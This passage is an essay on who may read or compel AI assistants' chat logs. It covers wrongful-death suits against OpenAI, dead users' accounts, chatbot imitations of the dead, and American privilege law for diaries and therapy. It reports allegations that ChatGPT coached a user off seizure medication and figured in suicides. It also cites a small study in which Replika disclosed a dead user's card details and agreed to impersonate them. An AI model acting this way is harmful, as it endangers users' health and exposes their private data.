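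The bank had only part of the record. Soelberg had posted several hours of YouTube videos in which he scrolled through his chats, but they don't include any specific conversation about killing his mother or himself, according to Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025), in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*. The lawsuit accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide the rest, which might show what he and ChatGPT discussed in his final days. According to Dataconomy, the complaint says OpenAI cited a separate confidentiality agreement. OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it would review the filings, but didn't address the merits.

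A confidentiality agreement is a weak reason to keep evidence from a court, because a protective order can limit who reads it. OpenAI's better argument is that Adams never used ChatGPT, so the model act gives her executor no right to her son's account. If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, it would also stop OpenAI from giving the account's contents to a civil litigant without the user's consent.

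Under *Ajemian*, the person who could consent for Soelberg is Emily Lyons, the administrator of his estate. She filed a separate federal lawsuit on December 29, 2025, according to *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Connecticut*, by her lawyers at Hagens Berman. Both estates blame OpenAI, but their interests in the chats aren't identical. A passage in which Soelberg planned the killing might help show that OpenAI missed a warning, but it would also show how much of the blame was his.

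In March 2026, OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss Lyons's case because it resembled the Adams case (Law360, *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al*). On April 13, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause it, reasoning that whether ChatGPT caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused her son's suicide (Courthouse News, *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*). Meanwhile, a California court had ordered twelve cases against OpenAI to proceed together (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026), and the Adams case later joined a group of about that size (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). These rulings leave open who may read the missing conversations.

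A decision about a living user suggests that Adams's estate could still get the chat logs. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to give an alleged stalker's chat logs to his ex-girlfriend's lawyers in her suit against the company (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). The ex-girlfriend had no authority to consent for him either. But she said she was in immediate danger, and another judge might be less willing to order disclosure in a case about a past death.

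### Families who already had the chats

After 16-year-old Adam Raine died by suicide in California in April 2025, his parents, Matthew and Maria, found his ChatGPT conversations on his phone, so they didn't need OpenAI's permission to read them. They sued OpenAI that August, and their *First Amended Complaint* names them both as individuals and as the people who inherited Adam's own legal claims. The conversations let them describe in detail how ChatGPT went from homework helper to what they called his "confidant and therapist", as Bloomberg Government reported in *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

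OpenAI used the same record in its defence. In November 2025 it filed the transcripts of Adam's chats under seal and told the court that, read in full, they showed ChatGPT had not caused his death. That was a legitimate response to quotations the company considered selective, and it shows why both sides need the whole log. If the bank's account is right, OpenAI relied on the full history against Adam's family but withheld a full history from another family.

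Other families have also had extensive records. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, died in February 2026, probably from uncontrolled seizures. Her parents allege that ChatGPT coached her to stop taking her seizure medication and encouraged her not to tell her doctor (Cara, 2026, *A Woman Asked ChatGPT How to Get Off Her Seizure Meds*). They base the claim on a review of more than 270,000 message logs (Astro Awani, *OpenAI berdepan saman baharu susulan kematian pengguna ChatGPT*). Without the chats, they would have had little reason to connect her death with an assistant.

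The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the deaths of five people, aged 16 to 48, among the coordinated lawsuits. Families who can read the user's chat log, for example because they know the phone passcode, are more likely to discover that they have a claim, so these cases probably underrepresent families without access.

### Asking the chatbot for a dead user's data

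A relative who gets into an account might make their request to the assistant itself. Van Kempen and colleagues tried this with ChatGPT and Replika. They set up three accounts on each service and gave each account an invented name, age, country, hobbies and credit card number. A day later, they asked what would happen to the account after the user's death and whether it could pass to the user's children. They also posed as a friend of the dead user and asked the chatbot to delete the history, reveal the user's age and card number, and pretend to be the user.

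ChatGPT consistently referred formal requests to OpenAI, refused to reveal personal data and declined to impersonate the dead user. But it indicated that someone with access to the account could have its history or memory deleted without proof of death. Replika also referred formal requests to its support staff, but it disclosed personal and financial information and agreed to impersonate the dead user.

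The researchers call these findings preliminary. Six accounts is a very small sample, both products have changed since, and a chatbot's description of company policy may be wrong. Someone who is logged in can also scroll through the chats without asking any questions. The disclosures matter more for details that the memory page doesn't show. Jarin and colleagues later found that such details are common in several products.

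As in a divorce, new questions can also change the saved memories, so the tenant's sister should export the data before she types anything.

### How much should a family be able to read?

The families who most need a record often have little formal authority to get it. *Who Acts When the User Is Gone?* (Khadka, Goswami and Das, 2026) analysed 800 Reddit posts about the accounts and devices of people who had died or were planning for death. Children were the largest group trying to act, at 28.6%, while executors and other legal representatives appeared in only a small share of posts. The most common problem was the dead person's phone or other device, because it often held the codes needed to open everything else. The researchers coded losing data as the main risk in 49.1% of posts.

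The Reddit posts are good evidence of what frustrates survivors, but not of how access should work overall. People who get into an account easily have less reason to ask Reddit for help, and the posts can't include objections from the dead users whose messages were read. One researcher also did all the coding.

Most of the 1,020 people in an Australian survey wanted some control over their data after death, and many of the 2,749 in a Japanese survey preferred deletion, according to van Kempen and colleagues. Neither survey covered conversations with an AI assistant specifically. People would probably want at least as much control over these conversations, since they tell assistants things they have kept from their families. A man who never told his parents he was gay may have discussed it with ChatGPT for years. If users expect their relatives to read everything, some will stop confiding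 in assistants, including those who are asking for help to stay alive.

Reading a dead user's chats can no longer embarrass them, and their family may have urgent reasons to look. Parents may want to know whether their child's death was an accident. An estate may have a claim against the provider. In that case the provider shouldn't make the final decision about confidentiality, because it would be protecting itself as well as the user. A lawyer may have to keep a client's secrets after the client dies, but the provider has no comparable duty that would justify withholding evidence of its own conduct.

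Khadka and colleagues suggest limiting access by purpose, so that someone who asks to preserve evidence, find a bill or close an account doesn't automatically get access to everything else. They also propose temporary holds on deletion, delayed disclosure and a way to appeal. These measures suit AI assistants well. The provider could preserve the tenant's account on proof of death and search it for insurance documents without showing the sister anything more. If she suspected that the assistant had contributed to the death, a judge could let a neutral reviewer read the last few months of the record and release the relevant parts.

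In Britain, the Online Safety Act 2023 already lets the regulator, Ofcom, require online services to provide information about a dead child's activity to help a coroner investigate. The Act did not clearly cover private chatbot conversations when Parliament passed it, but the principle of giving the record to an investigator first is sound.

A user's explicit wishes should normally decide whether relatives can browse the record after the user dies. But those wishes shouldn't prevent a court from examining evidence of wrongdoing, because users can't know in advance that an assistant will give them dangerous advice.

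Some bereaved relatives want researchers to see the record too. The journalist Laura Reiley lost her daughter, Sophie Rottenberg, to suicide in February 2025. Reiley found out that Sophie had talked to ChatGPT about killing herself and had used it to edit the note she left. Giacomazzo reports in *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role* that Reiley has urged OpenAI to let researchers study the conversations of users who have died. Such research could find dangerous patterns that no single family would notice. But removing names would not reliably hide who wrote a long conversation, so researchers should have to get permission from the user or the estate and follow strict limits on what they publish.

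### Having the record deleted

A family that can't read a dead user's account may still be able to close it. The model act lets a personal representative ask the provider to terminate the account, with a death certificate and proof of authority. At OpenAI, a relative could start with the support staff. *Deleting your ChatGPT account* says that people without access to the account holder's email can ask support for help, and that the company reviews deletion requests separately from billing questions.

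If nobody acts after a user dies, the provider's usual retention rules still apply. A ChatGPT history would stay in place, while Gemini's automatic deletion could remove much of the record before the estate was settled. In most places, the law doesn't require the provider to keep or delete the record when a user dies.

Relatives may also disagree. Khadka and colleagues describe conflicts in which a child wants to close an account and a partner wants to preserve its messages. The provider should preserve the account until the dispute is over, because deletion is permanent and any delay is usually temporary. An estate that may sue has another reason to wait, because deleting the chats could destroy its own evidence and breach its duty to preserve them.

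### Companions and imitations

An AI companion could, in principle, keep talking after its user dies. If the tenant had a Replika partner with three years of memories of their relationship, whether it continued would depend mainly on the company's terms and on someone paying for the subscription. Even the German ruling wouldn't clearly give an heir the right to keep talking to it, because the later order distinguished viewing an account from using it.

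A chatbot that answers as if it were the dead person is a different product. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (Spitale and Germani, 2025) describes one that Eugenia Kuyda built in 2016 from the text messages of Roman Mazurenko, a friend who had died in an accident. Its code reportedly became the basis for the companion app Replika. The paper also describes Joshua Barbeau, who talked to a simulation of his fiancée eight years after she died and found it comforting. The parents of the Chinese singer Qiao Renliang had the opposite reaction when fans made a video of their dead son without permission.

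Permission to read a dead user's words shouldn't include permission to generate new statements in their name. Spitale and Germani give the example of a person who would let their family read a diary but would not want an AI to use it to speak for them. They favour imitations that the person agreed to while alive, with clear labels and limits on who can use them. This is a sensible rule for assistant memory, since few users told ChatGPT their private troubles so that an AI could later imitate them.

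A chatbot built from an assistant's memory would also be a misleading replica of the user. The memory records how someone gave instructions to software, which may be nothing like how they joked with a sister. The assistant writes about half of a conversation, and some saved memories go beyond anything the user said. The chatbot could therefore repeat a wrong guess about the tenant's insomnia in the tenant's voice. If the sister asked it who should get the piano, its answer would not be evidence of what the tenant wanted.

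Current law leaves large gaps. A 2024 California law restricts digital replicas of dead performers and other well-known people in certain films and recordings, but it wouldn't normally stop a widow from making a private chatbot of her husband. Van Kempen and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act defines a deepfake as content resembling "existing persons", which may leave out the dead.

The companies that sell these products don't fill the gaps with clear public rules. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *Beloved Afterlives*, checked the public pages of 93 services, including 53 for dead people, 17 for dead pets, and others that make personas or cloned voices. For 82 of them, the pages had little information about consent or authority, and little about how someone could object. For 77, they had little about deleting or exporting the data. Some services may have better controls inside their accounts,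 which the researchers didn't open. But a brother who objects to an imitation made by his sister may have no account, and would then have only the public pages to rely on.

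## How has the law treated diaries and therapists' notes?

People often compare an AI assistant to a diary or a therapist, and American law treats diaries and therapy very differently. Courts have made people hand over private diaries, but they usually refuse to make anyone reveal what a patient said in therapy. Judges protect therapy because they want patients to get treatment and doubt that patients will speak honestly without confidentiality. A diary involves no relationship like the one between patient and therapist, and courts have rarely protected a document just because it is intimate.

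### When private papers were off limits

In 1884 the federal government tried to confiscate 35 cases of plate glass, accusing the importers of evading customs duty. Prosecutors wanted the invoice for an earlier shipment of 29 cases. Under an 1874 law, if the importers withheld the invoice, the court would treat the government's account of it as true, so they produced it under protest.

In *Boyd v. United States* (1886), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government could not use the invoice. Justice Joseph Bradley wrote that forcing people to produce their private papers as evidence against themselves was an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment. He thought it also violated the Fifth Amendment, which says no one may be "compelled in any criminal case to be a witness against himself". In his view, using a person's seized papers against them was much the same as making them testify.

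Taken literally, *Boyd* would have kept most diaries out of criminal trials, even if the police had a warrant. But the document in the case was a business record written by a supplier, so later judges could treat Bradley's remarks about personal papers as an aside.

### What Fisher and Doe left

By the 1970s the U.S. Supreme Court had abandoned much of *Boyd*. In *Fisher v. United States* (1976), taxpayers had collected their accountants' working papers and given them to their lawyers, and the tax authorities demanded the papers from the lawyers. The Court held that the Fifth Amendment stops the government from forcing people to give testimony that incriminates them, but does not protect privacy in general. Nobody had forced anyone to write these papers.

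Handing over a document can still count as testimony. By obeying a subpoena, a person admits that the papers exist, are in their possession and are the ones the government asked for. In *Fisher*, the government learned almost nothing new from those admissions. It already knew about the papers, and the taxpayers could not authenticate papers their accountants had prepared.

In *United States v. Doe* (1984), a business owner had more success against five subpoenas from a grand jury investigating corruption, which sought records such as phone bills and bank statements. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment did not protect the records' contents. But the lower courts had found that producing the records would incriminate him, so the government could not make him hand them over without formally granting him immunity for the act of production. That immunity did not have to cover the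 contents.

Neither case involved a diary, and in *Fisher* the Court left open the "special problems of privacy" that a demand for one might raise. The justices in *Doe* disagreed about how far their ruling went. Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that the Fifth Amendment gives "absolutely no protection for the contents of private papers of any kind". Thurgood Marshall replied that the case concerned business records, which are less private than diaries, and that there are some documents nobody should have to produce.

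The Supreme Court has not settled whether the Fifth Amendment protects the contents of personal papers. Will (1994), in *Dear Diary--Can You Be Used Against Me?*, found that four federal appeals courts gave them no protection, three still gave them some, and four had left the question open. In *United States v. Doe* (1984), Justice O'Connor wrote that the amendment does not protect them. Hers is the better reading, because the majority relied on the owner having created his records voluntarily, and people also write diaries voluntarily.

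Will argues that protecting the act of production safeguards intimate papers better than protecting their contents. That may be true of a diary in a drawer, since a suspect who hands it over reveals that it exists. Protecting the act of production helps the user of an AI assistant much less, because police who have seen ChatGPT on a suspect's phone can argue that they already know the conversation log exists.

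The government can also seek the records from the provider. The Supreme Court held in *Fisher* that a demand to someone else who holds the papers does not compel the accused to do anything, so a warrant served on OpenAI would not violate the user's Fifth Amendment rights. The user would have to rely on the Fourth Amendment and perhaps the Stored Communications Act.

In a civil lawsuit, the Fifth Amendment helps only someone who could face prosecution. The tenant from the earlier examples could not use it to refuse to give the landlord a diary about sleepless nights, because no one can be prosecuted for having insomnia.

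German constitutional law recognises a core of private life that the state may not enter, but a court still admitted a diary as evidence in a murder case. In 1989 the Federal Constitutional Court split four to four on whether the man's private notes could be used, and the tie left his conviction in place. The judges who would have allowed the notes reasoned partly that he had given up some control over his thoughts by writing them down. That reasoning would apply even more strongly to someone who sends their thoughts to a company.

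### Senator Packwood's diaries

Bob Packwood, a US senator from Oregon, had kept a daily diary since 1969, dictating it for a secretary to type. In December 1992 the Senate's ethics committee began investigating women's allegations of sexual misconduct against him. According to the Senate Select Committee on Ethics' *Resolution for Disciplinary Action* (1995), he gave the committee other documents but none of his diaries. His testimony in October 1993 showed that the diaries contained relevant information.

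Packwood's lawyers and the committee agreed on terms for reading his diaries. He could cover passages protected by attorney–client or doctor–patient privilege, and highly personal family material. In six days, the committee's staff read between 4,000 and 6,000 pages and marked almost 300 for copying. They then found entries from 1989 suggesting that he had sought financial help for his wife from people with an interest in legislation. His lawyer asked the committee to leave this for a separate inquiry. The committee refused, and Packwood stopped cooperating.

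The committee subpoenaed the diaries, and the Senate voted 94–6 to ask a court to enforce the subpoena. In *Senate Select Committee on Ethics v. Packwood* (1994), Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered Packwood to turn them over. Will notes that Jackson rejected the Fifth Amendment argument in only one paragraph. Chief Justice William Rehnquist refused to suspend the order, and Packwood dropped his appeal, citing legal bills of more than $1 million.

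Jackson did limit what the committee could read. Packwood could mask certain passages, and Kenneth Starr, whom Jackson appointed as a special master, checked the masking. The committee eventually received more than 2,600 single-spaced pages, covering almost every day from 1989 through 1993.

These limits kept some passages from the committee, but it could still use the rest to open new lines of inquiry. In May 1994, after its staff had read the typed diaries, the committee widened its investigation to cover whether Packwood had solicited financial support for his wife. A judge who orders someone to produce years of assistant conversations should decide beforehand what the other side may do with unrelated information it finds, because a request about one subject can otherwise turn into a search for anything damaging.

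The typist testified that Packwood had also altered some of the recordings after the investigation began. Jackson had the tapes and transcripts deposited with the court while he considered the case. A similar step would be useful for saved memories, because an assistant may rewrite them even if nobody is trying to hide anything. The committee found that Packwood had illegally obstructed its inquiry and unanimously recommended his expulsion. He resigned in 1995.

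### Why therapy is different

In June 1991 Mary Lu Redmond, an Illinois police officer, shot and killed Ricky Allen while responding to a fight. She said he had been about to stab someone, but his relatives testified that he was unarmed when he came out of the building. When his estate sued, its lawyers learned that Redmond had since attended about 50 counselling sessions with Karen Beyer, a licensed clinical social worker. They wanted Beyer's notes so they could question Redmond about what she had said.

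Redmond and Beyer defied an order to disclose what the notes said. The trial judge told the jury it could presume that the notes would have hurt Redmond's case, and the jury awarded the estate $545,000. An appeals court overturned the verdict. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 7–2 in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996) that both the conversations and the notes were privileged.

Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that a doctor can often treat a physical illness with an examination and tests, while a psychotherapist needs the patient to talk frankly about memories, emotions and fears. Patients may hold back if they think a court could later expose what they say. Stevens also thought that courts would lose little evidence by recognising a privilege for these conversations, because many patients would never make damaging admissions without it. All 50 states already had some version of the privilege.

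The appeals court had wanted judges to weigh each patient's privacy against the need for evidence. The Supreme Court rejected this approach because patients have to decide what to tell a therapist long before a judge decides whether it stays private. The Court said an uncertain privilege is "little better than no privilege at all".

Justice Antonin Scalia objected that the privilege would sometimes prevent people from proving valid claims. He doubted that many patients worried about litigation, and asked how psychotherapy had become so popular without a federal privilege. He added that people had always taken their troubles to parents, friends and bartenders, and that none of those conversations were privileged.

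Justice Scalia asked how psychotherapy had become popular before it had a privilege, if patients needed one to speak freely. That question is even harder to answer for AI assistants, because people already tell them a great deal without any privilege, although many probably don't realise that a court could order them to hand over the conversation.

The majority extended the privilege to social workers partly because they treat people who cannot afford a psychiatrist. Many people use AI assistants because they cannot afford one either, but the Court protected conversations with a licensed psychotherapist during diagnosis or treatment. ChatGPT has no licence, and most conversations with it are not treatment.

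Some state laws are broader. Scalia pointed out that an Illinois statute also covered anyone the patient reasonably believed was legally allowed to provide therapy. Even this statute would be unlikely to help someone who knew they were talking to software. Since August 2025, Illinois has barred companies from offering AI therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it.

### Dangerous patients

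In 1969 a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police detained him briefly, but nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. Her parents sued, and the California Supreme Court held in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976) that therapists can have a duty to protect a patient's potential victim.

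San Mateo County Health's *Duty to Warn Potential Victims* explains that a California therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient is dangerous must warn a foreseeable victim or take other suitable action. The therapist may have to reveal confidential information to do so. Other states have adopted their own versions, some of which permit a warning without requiring one. Many states also require therapists to report child abuse.

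A therapist who warns a victim may not have to testify against the patient later. In *United States v. Hayes* (2000), a federal appeals court held that a postal worker's therapists could warn the supervisor he had threatened, but prosecutors could not use their testimony to convict him. California's evidence code, by contrast, removes the privilege when a therapist reasonably believes that a patient is dangerous and that disclosure is necessary to prevent the danger, as *People v. Wharton* explains.

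Prosecutors relied on this exception after Lyle and Erik Menendez killed their parents in Beverly Hills in 1989. Police seized tapes from the safe deposit box of their psychologist, Jerome Oziel. According to *Menendez v. Superior Court (People)*, an earlier ruling in the case, the tapes included Oziel's spoken notes on three sessions in October and November and a recording of a December session. Quimbee's *Menendez v. Superior Court*, a study guide, says Lyle threatened Oziel during the first two sessions because Erik had confessed to him.

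In *Menendez v. Superior Court* (1992), the California Supreme Court upheld the therapist-patient privilege in part. According to Casebriefs, the notes on the two sessions that included threats lost their protection, but the notes on the later November session and the recording from December kept theirs. The court therefore treated each session separately, although they all concerned the same killings.

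Users of AI assistants would not get this session-by-session protection. OpenAI can report a dangerous user to the police, much as a therapist can, but no privilege would limit how prosecutors used the conversation. Prosecutors could also seek a warrant for the rest of the log.

### Patients who go to court

Patients can lose the privilege by relying on their own mental condition in a lawsuit. The Menendez brothers did so at their first trial in 1993. The judge ruled that their defence had made their state of mind an issue, so jurors could hear the December tape that the state's highest court had protected a year earlier.

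Civil courts disagree about how much a patient must claim before losing the privilege that protects therapy records. Some federal judges let the other side see the records whenever someone seeks compensation for emotional distress. Others preserve the privilege if the person claims only the distress that anyone might feel, or does not plan to use the therapy as evidence. If a tenant sued a landlord over a few bad nights caused by noise, many judges would protect what the tenant told a therapist, but the landlord would have a much better chance of seeing the records if the tenant claimed that the noise had caused severe depression.

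The tenant's messages to ChatGPT about the same nights are not privileged. A person who describes the same symptoms to a therapist and an assistant may therefore protect the therapist's notes but still have to hand over the detailed account they gave the assistant in their own words.

The privilege is harder to uphold in custody disputes, because the judge must also protect the child. Under a Massachusetts statute, a judge can hold a private hearing and order disclosure if a therapist has significant evidence about a parent's ability to care for the child. The judge must find that the child's welfare matters more than protecting the therapy. New Jersey's highest court was more cautious in *Kinsella v. Kinsella* (1997), telling judges to consider an independent expert's evaluation before opening a parent's therapy records.

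Both states ask judges to do the balancing that the Supreme Court rejected in *Jaffee*. Balancing is easier to justify when a child may be in danger, but it makes confidentiality harder to predict. New Jersey's approach limits the harm to confidentiality, because an expert can assess how a parent is coping now without exposing years of private conversations. Judges should use it for assistant memory too, especially because a parent's late-night messages may be a poor guide to how that parent behaves with their children.

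Professional rules, which the Court cited in *Jaffee*, require therapists to explain the limits of confidentiality at the start of treatment. A patient in Massachusetts can therefore learn about the custody exception before saying anything. A companion app user might have to find the equivalent warning in a privacy policy.

### Notes kept apart from the medical file

Federal privacy rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) give extra protection to psychotherapy notes. These are notes in which a mental health professional records or analyses what a patient said in a counselling session, and which are kept separate from the rest of the medical record. The definition excludes prescriptions, session times, test results and summaries of the patient's diagnosis, symptoms, treatment plan or progress.

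A therapist generally needs the patient's written authorisation to give these notes to anyone else, even another doctor. Even the patient has no right under HIPAA to see them. HIPAA makes exceptions, including for some serious threats and for disclosures required by another law or a court order. The notes' main protection in court is therefore the therapist–patient privilege.

HIPAA does not cover most AI companions. It applies to health insurers, certain companies that process health data, healthcare providers who handle transactions such as insurance claims electronically, and contractors who work for any of these. A company that sells an app for friendship or general advice is normally none of these. HIPAA's special protection for therapists' notes also applies only to notes written by a mental health professional, which excludes the information Replika stores about its user.

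If a clinic offered its patients an assistant, HIPAA would normally protect the conversations as health information. But they probably wouldn't count as psychotherapy notes unless a therapist recorded or analysed them and kept the result separately. Saved memories would be even less likely to count. A memory that the tenant has insomnia and is trying a new bedtime routine looks much like the summary of symptoms and treatment that the definition excludes.

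### After the patient or client dies

In July 1993 Vincent Foster, a lawyer in the Clinton White House, met a private attorney, James Hamilton, to discuss possible investigations into the firing of the White House travel office's staff. Hamilton took three pages of notes. Foster killed himself nine days later. Kenneth Starr, the special master from the Packwood case, began investigating the Clinton administration as independent counsel in August 1994, and in December 1995 a grand jury demanded the notes at his request.

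In *Swidler & Berlin v. United States* (1998), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that attorney–client privilege survived Foster's death. Chief Justice Rehnquist reasoned that people may care about what disclosure after their death would do to their reputation, friends and family. A client who expected a lawyer to reveal everything after the client died might therefore say less while alive. The Court again declined to let judges weigh the need for evidence in each case. It recognised a long-standing exception for disputes between people who claim through the same dead client, such as heirs, because disclosure can help carry out the client's wishes.

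The therapist–patient privilege also generally survives death, but someone else can often waive it. In California, for example, the dead patient's personal representative controls it. HIPAA protects health information for 50 years after death, but the representative can usually authorise disclosure, so the notes may become public even if the privilege keeps them from a prosecutor.

The best-known example is the poet Anne Sexton's therapy tapes. Her psychiatrist, Martin Orne, recorded their sessions in the 1960s, partly because she had trouble remembering them. She killed herself in 1974, and Orne later gave about 300 hours of recordings to her biographer, Diane Middlebrook, with permission from Sexton's daughter and literary executor, Linda Gray Sexton. Middlebrook's biography appeared in 1991.

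Orne argued that Sexton, who had written openly about her illness, would have wanted to share the tapes to help others. Many psychiatrists objected that she had never clearly agreed to this, and some of her relatives also objected. Her poetry is weak evidence of consent, because a poet chooses what to publish and revises it first. Similarly, a user may post about their depression online without wanting anyone to read the conversations with an assistant in which they first tried to describe it.

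### How assistant memory compares

Email and cloud storage are closer to assistant memory than diaries or therapists' notes are, in that a company holds the records. The law protects them mainly by limiting what that company may disclose, and those limits may not fit a chatbot. The table shows the usual American position.

| | Diary | Therapist's notes | Email and cloud files | Assistant memory |
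|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds it | The writer | The therapist or clinic | The provider, often with copies on the user's devices | The provider, plus anything the user exports |
| Does another person owe a duty of confidence? | Usually not | Yes, under professional rules and health privacy law | No professional duty, though contracts and privacy laws bind the provider | No professional duty, though contracts and privacy laws bind the provider |
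| Who can compel disclosure | An opponent in a lawsuit; police with a warrant, or a grand jury if the act of production is not protected | Usually nobody without the patient's consent, except where a patient is dangerous, relies on their mental state or is in some custody disputes | An opponent, through the user; police, usually with a warrant | An opponent, through the user and perhaps the provider; police, probably with a warrant |
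| What happens at death | It passes to the heirs with other belongings | The privilege generally survives, but a representative can often waive it | The provider usually needs the user's earlier consent, or a court order, to release messages | Probably the same as email, if courts treat the chats as communications |
| Where the comparison with assistant memory breaks | A diary does not reply, ask for details or put a copy on a company's servers | A therapist has training, a licence and a personal duty to the patient | An email provider carries or stores the user's words, while an assistant writes replies and may draw its own conclusions about the user | — |

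## Should assistant memory have a privilege of its own?

None of these older rules fits assistant memory well, so some people want a new one. Under an AI privilege, a user could refuse to hand over a conversation with ChatGPT, much as a patient can refuse to reveal what they told a therapist. The argument for this is fairly strong when people use an assistant to prepare a legal case, but weaker for most other things they tell it. Narrower rules would protect users in some disputes but not in others.

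### What the advocates want

In a 2024 interview about an AI health-coaching company, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested a privilege for conversations with AI. Business Insider quoted him as saying that none existed, "but maybe there should be." In June 2025 he wrote on X that "talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor." *AI Conversations Feel Private. Could They Be Privileged?* (Ward, 2025) describes the post as a response to the order that made OpenAI preserve deleted chats. Ward also cites a 2007 article by Matthew Werner that proposed a limited privilege for search queries.

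The historian Nils Gilman proposed a fuller version in a November 2025 New York Times essay, available as DT Next's *Chatbot confessions*. His "AI interaction privilege" would protect conversations in which users seek advice or work through their emotions. Users could mark a session as protected in the app or claim the privilege later in court. It would not cover someone who used AI to plan or commit a crime. The provider would have to report any user it reasonably believes is an immediate danger to someone "or has already caused harm".

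That last condition goes too far. Taken literally, it would require OpenAI to report a user who confessed to an old hit-and-run, though a therapist would normally keep that confession confidential. OpenAI has no such duty now, so some users would have less privacy with Gilman's privilege than without it.

*AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, a September 2026 paper by the law professors Roth and Wexler, makes the more modest argument that courts can protect many conversations under existing law. Attorney–client privilege already covers some communications with people who aren't lawyers, such as interpreters and accountants, if the client needs their help to get legal services from a lawyer. In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), a federal appeals court asked whether the helper was "necessary, or at least highly useful". The client could choose the helper, as when someone brings their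 own interpreter to a meeting.

Roth and Wexler would apply the same test to AI assistants. A client might pass it by showing that they used Claude to organise their facts for an overworked public defender, but a client who only wanted a second opinion usually wouldn't pass. Roth and Wexler accept that the executive in *Heppner* might have lost under this test too.

People without a lawyer can't show that a chatbot helped them work with one, so Roth and Wexler rely on work-product protection for them. *Confidentiality of AI Conversations* (Vyas, 2026) would strengthen that protection by treating these litigants' prompts and the AI's answers like a lawyer's opinions. Precedent in parts of the South conflicts with this approach. As Roth and Wexler note, a federal appeals court held in 1981 that material a client prepares can't be work product. A federal judge in Alabama applied that rule in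 2017 to notes a defendant had emailed to himself.

These scholarly proposals cover legal preparation. They would do nothing for someone who tells a companion app about their loneliness.

### The Arizona bill

The Arizona House of Representatives' one-sentence *House Bill 2410* (2026) would have made a person's communication with an AI privileged if the person could have claimed a privilege when seeking the same advice from a human professional. Arizona's existing privileges cover lawyers, doctors, clergy and behavioural health professionals, according to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2410* (2026).

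The sponsor, Alexander Kolodin, argued that people get the best medical and legal advice only if they can admit what they might have done wrong. He expected the courts to work out the details (Sievers, 2026, *Legislature tackles AI regulation as lawmakers warn part-time session can’t keep pace*). The House passed the bill 53–4 in February. A Senate committee held it in March, and it died in June (BillTrack50, 2026).

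The bill left much for the courts to decide. It did not require the provider to keep conversations confidential or say who could waive the privilege. It might not have covered companion apps, because someone who chats about their day isn't seeking a professional's advice. It also wouldn't have helped a defendant like Heppner, since federal courts apply their own privilege rules in criminal cases.

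### Wigmore's four conditions

Courts and scholars often test a proposed privilege against four conditions that the American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore set out in the early twentieth century:

1. People communicate in the belief that what they say will stay confidential.
2. The relationship can't work properly without that confidentiality.
3. The community wants to encourage the relationship.
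4. Disclosure would harm the relationship more than it would help courts decide cases correctly.

Robbins's *Against an AI Privilege* uses a similar list but adds that the relationship must be between humans and that the listener must have an enforceable duty of confidentiality. An AI assistant fails the first added requirement by definition. Wigmore's conditions are a fairer test because they allow that people might need confidentiality from a machine.

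### Would people confide less without a privilege?

Robbins points out that nobody has shown that people need a privilege to benefit from AI. People already confide in it without one, but many don't know the risk. TechSpot reports that after defence lawyers obtained the teenager R.K.C.'s ChatGPT history, the lawyer Mike Morgan said a fifteen-year-old may confide in a chatbot "without realizing that it could end up in a defense expert's report". Users may become more careful as more chats turn up in court.

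Researchers could test this fairly directly by asking people to discuss a real problem with an assistant, and telling some of them beforehand that a court might obtain the conversation. If those people admitted to much less drinking, for example, advocates would have some of the evidence they lack. They could tell a third group that a privilege with several exceptions protected them, to see whether it restored any candour.

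People who can't afford a therapist make the case for a privilege harder to judge. The Nation (2025) cites a 2022 survey in which 80% of Americans called cost a leading barrier to mental health care. Honest conversations with an assistant may be especially valuable to these people, but they may keep talking to it with or without a privilege because they have nobody else to ask.

### Do providers offer real confidentiality?

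A user may sincerely believe a conversation is private, but the provider's practices can make that belief unreasonable. Mireshghallah and Li found that by autumn 2025 the major providers trained models on ordinary users' conversations unless the user opted out. At OpenAI, clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down could make the whole conversation available for training even if the user had opted out.

The stored log of a user's messages threatens confidentiality more than training on them does, because people can read the log. The New York City Bar Association's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence, Privacy, and Privilege* explains that one person's message has a negligible effect on a model with billions of parameters. Another user is very unlikely to be able to extract that message from the model.

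In September 2026, two ChatGPT users alleged that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. This is only an allegation, but OpenAI does have staff read some flagged chats. Browning (2026) criticises companion apps for tracking users and sharing data with advertisers.

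Information can stay confidential even when other people have access to it. A therapist's receptionist, for example, may see patients' files. Lawfare notes that storing privileged documents in the cloud doesn't waive the privilege if the storage company takes reasonable care. The New York City Bar Association adds that a provider's warning about court orders shouldn't decide whether information is confidential, since no company can promise to defy a court.

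But the receptionist is helping to treat the patient, while a contractor who reads chats to improve a product is working for the company. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege* argues that it is hard to justify hiding conversations from courts while letting the provider examine them for training or advertising. It suggests that a credible privilege might have to bar the provider from protected chats or make access technically impossible. The argument is persuasive, and either restriction would require large changes to the most popular assistants.

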